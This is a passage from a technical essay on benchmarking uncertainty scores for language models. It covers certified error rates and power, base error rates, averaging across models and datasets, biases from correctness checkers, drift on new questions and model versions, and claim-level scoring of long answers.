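- **The meaning of ±.** It is usually the standard deviation across re-splits. With equal halves, that is a fair stand-in for the standard error of the average. If the authors divided it by the square root of the number of splits, multiply it back.
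- **Differences.** If there are no paired differences, compute the unpaired standard error from the two powers and the number of right test answers. A gap several times that size is probably real unless the thresholds are very unstable. A smaller one may be real too, but the table can't settle it.
- **Grouped questions.** For datasets with many questions per passage, the intervals should come from resampling passages.
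- **Selection.** Count the estimators, settings and error levels the authors tried, including any in the appendix. If the headline result is the best of many, look for a second measurement on fresh questions.

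## Comparing across models, datasets and correctness checkers

A paired test compares two estimators on one model, one set of questions and one set of labels. Most published tables cover several models and datasets. Two rows in such a table can differ because one model is more accurate, one set of questions is harder, or a different procedure marked the answers, even if the uncertainty score works equally well in both.

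### How the base error rate affects power

At a fixed $\alpha$, a model that makes more mistakes needs a better score to reach the same power. If the rule accepts a share $T$ of the right answers and a share $F$ of the wrong ones, it must satisfy $T \ge F\cdot\frac{e(1-\alpha)}{(1-e)\alpha}$, and the right-hand side grows with the base error rate $e$. For example, suppose two models' scores separate right from wrong answers equally well, both with the ROC curve $T=F^{0.18}$ and an AUROC of 0.85. With unlimited calibration labels and $\alpha=0.05$, power is 0.85 for the model with a 10% base error rate and 0.63 for the model with a 30% base error rate.

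Real models can differ in both accuracy and score quality, as in Dong and Shinnou's results on CommonsenseQA. These are the powers with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Error level $\alpha$ | Qwen2.5-3B (base error 23.9%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (base error 27.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.176 (66 of 100 splits feasible) | 0.391 (all splits feasible) |
| 0.10 | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| 0.15 | 0.805 | 0.770 |
| 0.20 | 0.909 | 0.874 |

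LLaMA makes more mistakes overall, yet at the 5% error level its power is more than twice Qwen's, or more than three times if failed splits count as zero. Its score must therefore be better at ranking right answers first. Qwen is ahead from 10% upwards, but at 10% this seems to be because it is more accurate. The error rates and powers imply that at 10% LLaMA's rule accepts 61% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones, while Qwen's accepts 62% and 20%. If LLaMA had Qwen's base error rate and its score still separated right from wrong answers as well as it does now, its power would be about 0.65, slightly above Qwen's, based on interpolation between the published levels.

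Someone choosing a model to deploy should compare the number of right answers shown, because that number also reflects the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues report these numbers in *LEC* for the same two models under their own calibration rule. At $\alpha=0.05$ the rule accepts more right answers from LLaMA (1,579, against 965 from Qwen), but at 0.10 it accepts more from Qwen (2,569, against 2,357 from LLaMA), so the better model to deploy depends on the error level.

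The score behind the CommonsenseQA results is unclear. Dong and Shinnou call semantic entropy with ten samples their main score, but they name it only in the TriviaQA captions. The CommonsenseQA results look more like they came from entropy computed from the model's logits. Ten samples over five options can split in only 30 ways, which would leave large groups of tied scores and make the test error uneven, but for both models the test error stays about one point below the limit at every level. Many of the powers also match those in *LEC*, where logit entropy is the default for multiple-choice questions. The LLaMA–Qwen comparison is therefore probably not evidence about a black-box score, although base error affects every score in the same way.

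### Averaging over models

Averaging power over models and error levels shrinks the differences between estimators when it includes cases where both score 1.0, or where the error level is infeasible and both score zero. The TriviaQA power table in *LEC* shows the effect of values at 1.0, though it compares calibration rules rather than estimators. It covers eight models and five error levels, and 23 of the 40 values with the Clopper–Pearson bound are exactly 1.0. The rule proposed in the paper has higher power by as much as 9.8 points (Qwen2.5-7B at $\alpha=0.05$), but by only 2.1 points on average over the whole table. At $\alpha=0.15$, the two models still below 1.0 gain 5.3 and 5.8 points, and the average gain over all eight is 1.4 points.

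One remedy is to give each model an error level that suits its base error rate. Fixing the ratio $\alpha/e$ comes close, but fixing the ratio of the odds is exact:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

The condition on the ROC curve then becomes $T\ge kF$ for every model, so models with the same curve have the same power, apart from the margin that calibration needs. With $k=5$, a base error rate of 10% gives $\alpha=2.2\%$ and one of 30% gives 7.9%. The disadvantage is that users did not choose these error levels. The more accurate model also needs more labels. With 100 preset thresholds, an error-free block must contain at least 346 answers to pass at 2.2% and at least 93 at 7.9%. The base error rate should come from the pilot sample, because an $\alpha$ computed from the calibration labels would no longer be fixed in advance.

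Another option is to count the models on which each estimator wins. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) does this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two estimators, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Elo ratings work even when the estimators were run on sets of tasks that only partly overlap. But a win by half a point counts as much as a win by twenty, so an estimator that wins narrowly on six models and loses badly on four comes out ahead. Results on six versions of one model family are also likely to be very similar, so they are not six independent comparisons.

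An evaluator can also equalise the base error rates by keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models have base error rates of 24% and 27% and are both wrong on 15% of questions, this keeps 79% of the questions, and each model's base error rate becomes 19%. The dropped questions are probably the most informative, since only one model gets them right. The resulting certificate would also be useless in practice, because a deployed system can't identify which questions another model would get right.

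To rank estimators, it seems best to report the paired difference for each model separately, at error levels chosen from that model's base error rate in a pilot. The evaluator can then average these differences, as long as they chose the models and levels to include before seeing the results.

### Averaging over datasets

Averages over datasets can also hide reversals. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared about thirty scores over eleven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. It tested the black-box scores on GPT-4o-mini and on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

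Scores based on the diversity of sampled answers clearly beat the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA and CoQA, but stated confidence did better on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Three of the diversity-based scores, EigV, Deg and Ecc, ranked highest on average across all the question-answering datasets and models, so someone who used that average to choose a score for multiple-choice questions would choose the wrong kind.

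A larger comparison of black-box scores, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), also found no method that was best throughout. It tested 24 methods on four models and four dataset settings. On open-ended questions, the methods that performed well included those that compare candidate answers and those that average stated confidence over several samples. On multiple choice, methods that use the known list of options had the advantage. The study measured ranking and calibration, not power, so its results can help in choosing estimators for a power comparison but can't show which will have the highest power.

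Results at a certified error level vary even more. Badshah and colleagues calibrated when to accept a judge model's verdict on another model's answer. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and at most 10% wrong verdicts, the share of verdicts accepted was:

| Model that wrote the answers | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 5% | 89% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 46% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

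On PopQA, the acceptance rate fell from 89% to 4% when a larger model wrote the answers, with the same judge, type of score and error level. This is probably because the smaller model rarely knows obscure facts, so "wrong" is nearly always the correct verdict on its answers. The larger model gets more of them right, which makes its answers harder to judge.

### What the correctness checker decides

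Error and power both depend on how the checker decides that an answer is correct, which varies between papers. For open-ended questions in *COIN*, Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if its sentence-embedding similarity to the reference is above 0.7. *LEC* and Dong and Shinnou's experiments use a cutoff of 0.6, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier paper that used 0.9. *COIN* and *LEC* also offer two-way entailment and a model judge as alternatives, while Badshah and colleagues check answers with exact match, word overlap and a model.

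A cutoff of 0.6 may be too lenient for short factual answers, since the names of two kings, or two dates in the same decade, can have similar embeddings. Dong and Shinnou report that, with this cutoff, Qwen2.5-3B gets only 16.3% of TriviaQA questions wrong. Terven and colleagues used exact match with Qwen3-14B, a newer and much larger model, and 42.9% of the answers it gave were wrong. The prompts and question samples differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.

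Exact match is too strict. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses, using labels proposed by ChatGPT. The reviewer judged 40 of the 62 responses that exact match had marked wrong to be right, and agreed with all 64 that it had marked right. These proportions don't apply to the whole test set, because the sample was chosen to cover different kinds of cases. Correcting the reviewed labels barely changed the comparison of methods, with the learned selector's lead on TriviaQA falling from 0.0183 to 0.0180.

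### Why small labelling errors matter at 2%

Suppose the checker marks a share $a$ of right answers as wrong and a share $b$ of wrong answers as right, whatever their uncertainty scores. If the true error among accepted answers is $r$, the error according to the labels is

$$r' = a+(1-a-b)\,r .$$

With $a=0.02$, $r'$ is at least 2% at every threshold, even for a perfect score that accepts only right answers. A valid calibration rule with $\alpha=0.02$ will therefore certify a threshold on at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. Among 1,000 accepted calibration answers, about 20 right answers would count as errors, but the Clopper–Pearson bound with 100 preset thresholds allows only six errors.

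Relaxing $\alpha$ to 3% makes certification possible, but it takes many accepted answers. With perfect labels, the perfect score needs 250 accepted answers to pass at one of 100 preset thresholds. If 2% of right answers are marked wrong, it needs roughly 4,500 for an 80% chance of passing.

A lenient checker has the opposite effect. If $a=0$ and $b=0.3$, an error rate of 2% according to the labels means a true error rate of 2.9%, and with $b=0.5$ it means 4%. The certificate is still valid for the labels, but its users probably care about false answers rather than low similarity scores.

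Ielanskyi et al. and Santilli et al. both show that purely random labelling errors don't favour any estimator when AUROC is the measure. In Ielanskyi et al.'s formula, flipping labels with probability $p$ changes AUROC to $(1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}+p$. The formula holds when right and wrong answers are equally common, in which case $p=0.02$ lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.88. With a base error rate of 10%, the same flips lower it to 0.84, because many of the answers marked wrong are then right. The order of the estimators stays the same in both cases.

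However, the checker's mistakes can change how estimators rank by power. If the checker marks 2% of right answers wrong, a 5% limit on the labelled error is a limit of about 3.1% on the true error. Two estimators may rank differently at a true error of 3.1% than at 5%.

Checking labels by hand matters most for strict rules, and it also takes the least work there, because a strict rule accepts few answers marked wrong and a person can review all of them. Reviewing only those would lower the measured error but miss any wrong answers marked right, so the reviewer also needs to check a random sample of accepted answers marked right. The reviewer shouldn't see the uncertainty scores. The review should cover the answers accepted by any of the estimators, so that no estimator gets cleaner labels than another. If the corrected labels are used for calibration, the evaluator has to set the review procedure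 in advance, and it can't depend on the calibrated threshold.

### How the checker changes the ranking

Labelling errors distort a comparison most when they are related to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven correctness checkers based on word overlap, embeddings or language models. Changing only the checker changed the methods' ranking by AUROC. They also had four people label each of 450 answers. Model judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, agreed best with these labels. The sentence-embedding checker's agreement with the labels depended strongly on its cutoff, and the best cutoff varied by task. This is a particular concern for the results in *COIN* and *LEC*, which use such a checker by default on open-ended questions.

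Answer length explains part of the disagreement. Several uncertainty methods give longer answers higher uncertainty scores, and a word-overlap checker is more likely to mark longer answers wrong because the extra words dilute the overlap with a short reference. These methods then appear to detect errors when they are detecting length. When Santilli and colleagues used answer length itself as a baseline, it was competitive under the word-overlap and embedding checkers but came last under the model judges.

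Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much someone could gain by picking a favourable checker. As a reference, they averaged results over several model judges and counted how often each method was among the top three. They then repeated the count with the checker that suited each method best:

| Method | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable checker |
|---|---|---|
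| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Model judges are noisy too. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten helped little further. Judges also did poorly when the model had to write text satisfying given constraints. The reference text could meet the constraints but mean something completely different from the model's text. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, ranked the methods in a way related to the true ranking.

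Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the result separately for each judge and averaging the results, rather than averaging the labels. This works for ranking estimators, but certifying an error rate requires a single definition of a wrong answer. A benchmark can use the majority vote of several judges for the certified results, then repeat the comparison with each judge's labels to see whether the same estimator ranks first. Questions with an exact check, such as code with unit tests, avoid this problem.

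### When one model supplies both the score and the label

If the entailment model behind semantic entropy, Deg or EigV also checks the displayed answer against the reference, its mistakes affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness label. When it treats "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as different answers, the samples seem to disagree and the right answer is marked wrong, so the estimator appears to have caught an error. When it treats 1987 and 1988 as equivalent, a wrong answer can get a low uncertainty score and be labelled correct.

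This bias can determine which estimator scores better. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the entailment model wrongly rejects 50 of those answers because of their wording. Semantic entropy and stated confidence each rank 600 right answers first. Semantic entropy's 600 include none of the 50, because the wording problem also raised their entropy scores. Stated confidence doesn't use the entailment model, so its 600 include about 33 of the 50 by chance. The labelled error is then 0% for semantic entropy and 5.6% for stated confidence, so only semantic entropy can certify its 600 answers at 5%, although every answer in both sets is right.

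Some of LM-Polygraph's translation results fit this pattern. The scores based on entailment were clearly best when Vashurin and colleagues measured translation quality with AlignScore, but no type of score was clearly best when they used COMET, a model built to measure translation quality. AlignScore and an entailment model do similar jobs, so they may make some of the same mistakes. It may also be that AlignScore measures the aspect of quality that these scores predict.

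Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model to estimate uncertainty and judge correctness, though they expect the inflation to be limited because a good judge makes few mistakes. This is less reassuring at $\alpha=0.02$, where a few mistakes per hundred answers determine whether the rule accepts any answers. They also suggest that a model judge and stated confidence might share biases, for example if a response's writing style affects both. Using a checker from a different model family, or exact match plus a manual review of the rejected answers, reduces the risk.

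### New questions and new model versions

A certificate applies to the mix of questions in the calibration set. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of easy questions with an error of 1%, and 30% of hard ones with an error of 8%:

| Share of hard questions | Acceptance rate | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (calibration) | 70% | 1.6% |
| 31% | 65% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 50% | 3.5% |

The model, score and threshold are the same in every row. A certificate at 2% based on the first row gives no protection once more than about 31% of questions are hard. A falling acceptance rate is a useful warning because the system can monitor the rate without labels. But the rate may not fall if the new questions involve common misconceptions, which the model can repeat in every sample.

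When Terven and colleagues moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, the error rate among accepted answers nearly tripled, to 63.6% for their original filter and 43.0% for their learned selector. The selector's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.787, so a score can still rank answers fairly well on new questions even when its old threshold no longer controls the error rate.

A model update can have the same effect without changing accuracy, so an accuracy test before and after the update would not detect it. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and ten samples each, there were 100 questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in 80% of samples, and 3.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong. If an update raises that 80% to 99%, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong rises to 13%.

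Some drift is harmless. Badshah and colleagues repeated their judge's web searches about three months later for 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The top three results had changed substantially, with an average overlap of 0.30 on TriviaQA and 0.24 on HotpotQA, where 1 means identical lists. With the old thresholds, the average error stayed below the limit at every level, and the acceptance rate changed by at most about six points. The questions, answers and judge model were unchanged, so this is evidence only about changing search results.

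An operator who can't pin the model version can regularly send the model a fixed set of questions and compare the distribution of scores with the one from calibration. If it has clearly changed, the operator needs to recalibrate the rule with new labels. Checking the error rate directly also takes new labels. About 400 newly labelled accepted answers give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

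### Newer models and longer answers

Most published power figures come from small open models tested on old datasets. *COIN* and Dong and Shinnou's paper use text models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and *LEC* adds one with 70 billion. All three use CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, which date from 2019 and 2017. Nobody seems to have published certified power for black-box scores on the leading models of 2026.

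Recent work on stronger models tends to use too few questions to certify low error rates. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) tests uncertainty scores on DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, using four sets of about 30 problems each from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions. If half of the 120 problems were used for calibration and the model got all 60 right, we still could not certify a single preset threshold at an error rate below 4.9%. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lists only 117 and 187 items for them. Even the larger set, once split in half, is too small to certify a 2% error rate.

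*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses *Learn then Test* to provide a finite-sample guarantee that a set of candidate responses contains a correct answer supported by valid reasoning with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee doesn't limit the error of a single displayed answer, so it can't be converted into power. Requiring valid reasoning is also stricter than the definition of correctness in most selective-answering papers, so a benchmark that adopted it would have higher base error rates.

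For longer outputs, the best evidence on ranking comes from Vashurin and colleagues, who grouped results by length for two base models. These are prediction rejection ratios with AlignScore as the quality measure:

| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer (needs logits) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
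| Deg, entailment | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Deg, non-contradiction | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Deg with entailment holds up best on long outputs, while Deg with non-contradiction does badly. But the columns probably differ in task as well as length, with the shortest outputs being mostly multiple-choice letters and the longest mostly translations, summaries and worked solutions. AlignScore may also favour the entailment-based scores here, as it may have done for translation.

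Marking a whole answer right or wrong stops being useful when the answer is longer than a few sentences. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 40 claims is entirely right only 45% of the time. *IUQ* (2026) therefore scores individual claims. With only text access to the model, it splits sampled responses into claims, asks the model questions about each claim in a separate session, and checks whether the answers contradict the claim.

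Claims from the same answer are not independent, which complicates calibrating a claim-level score. Using one randomly chosen claim per calibration answer solves this, but the certificate then applies to a random claim from a random answer, so each claim in a long answer counts for less.

The labels are also noisier. In LM-Polygraph's fact-checking task, GPT-4 marked claims in generated biographies as supported or unsupported. Its labels matched human labels 98% of the time in English and 89% of the time in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Even in English, the labelling error rate is as large as the error rate allowed by a rule calibrated to 2%.

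With stronger models, the checker's accuracy matters more on short answers too. If a model is wrong on 2% of questions and the checker marks 2% of right answers wrong, about half of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A comparison of estimators would then depend partly on which one best predicts the checker's mistakes. A power benchmark for current models needs several thousand questions that are hard enough for the models to get a substantial share wrong, and a checker whose mistakes are rare compared with $\alpha$.
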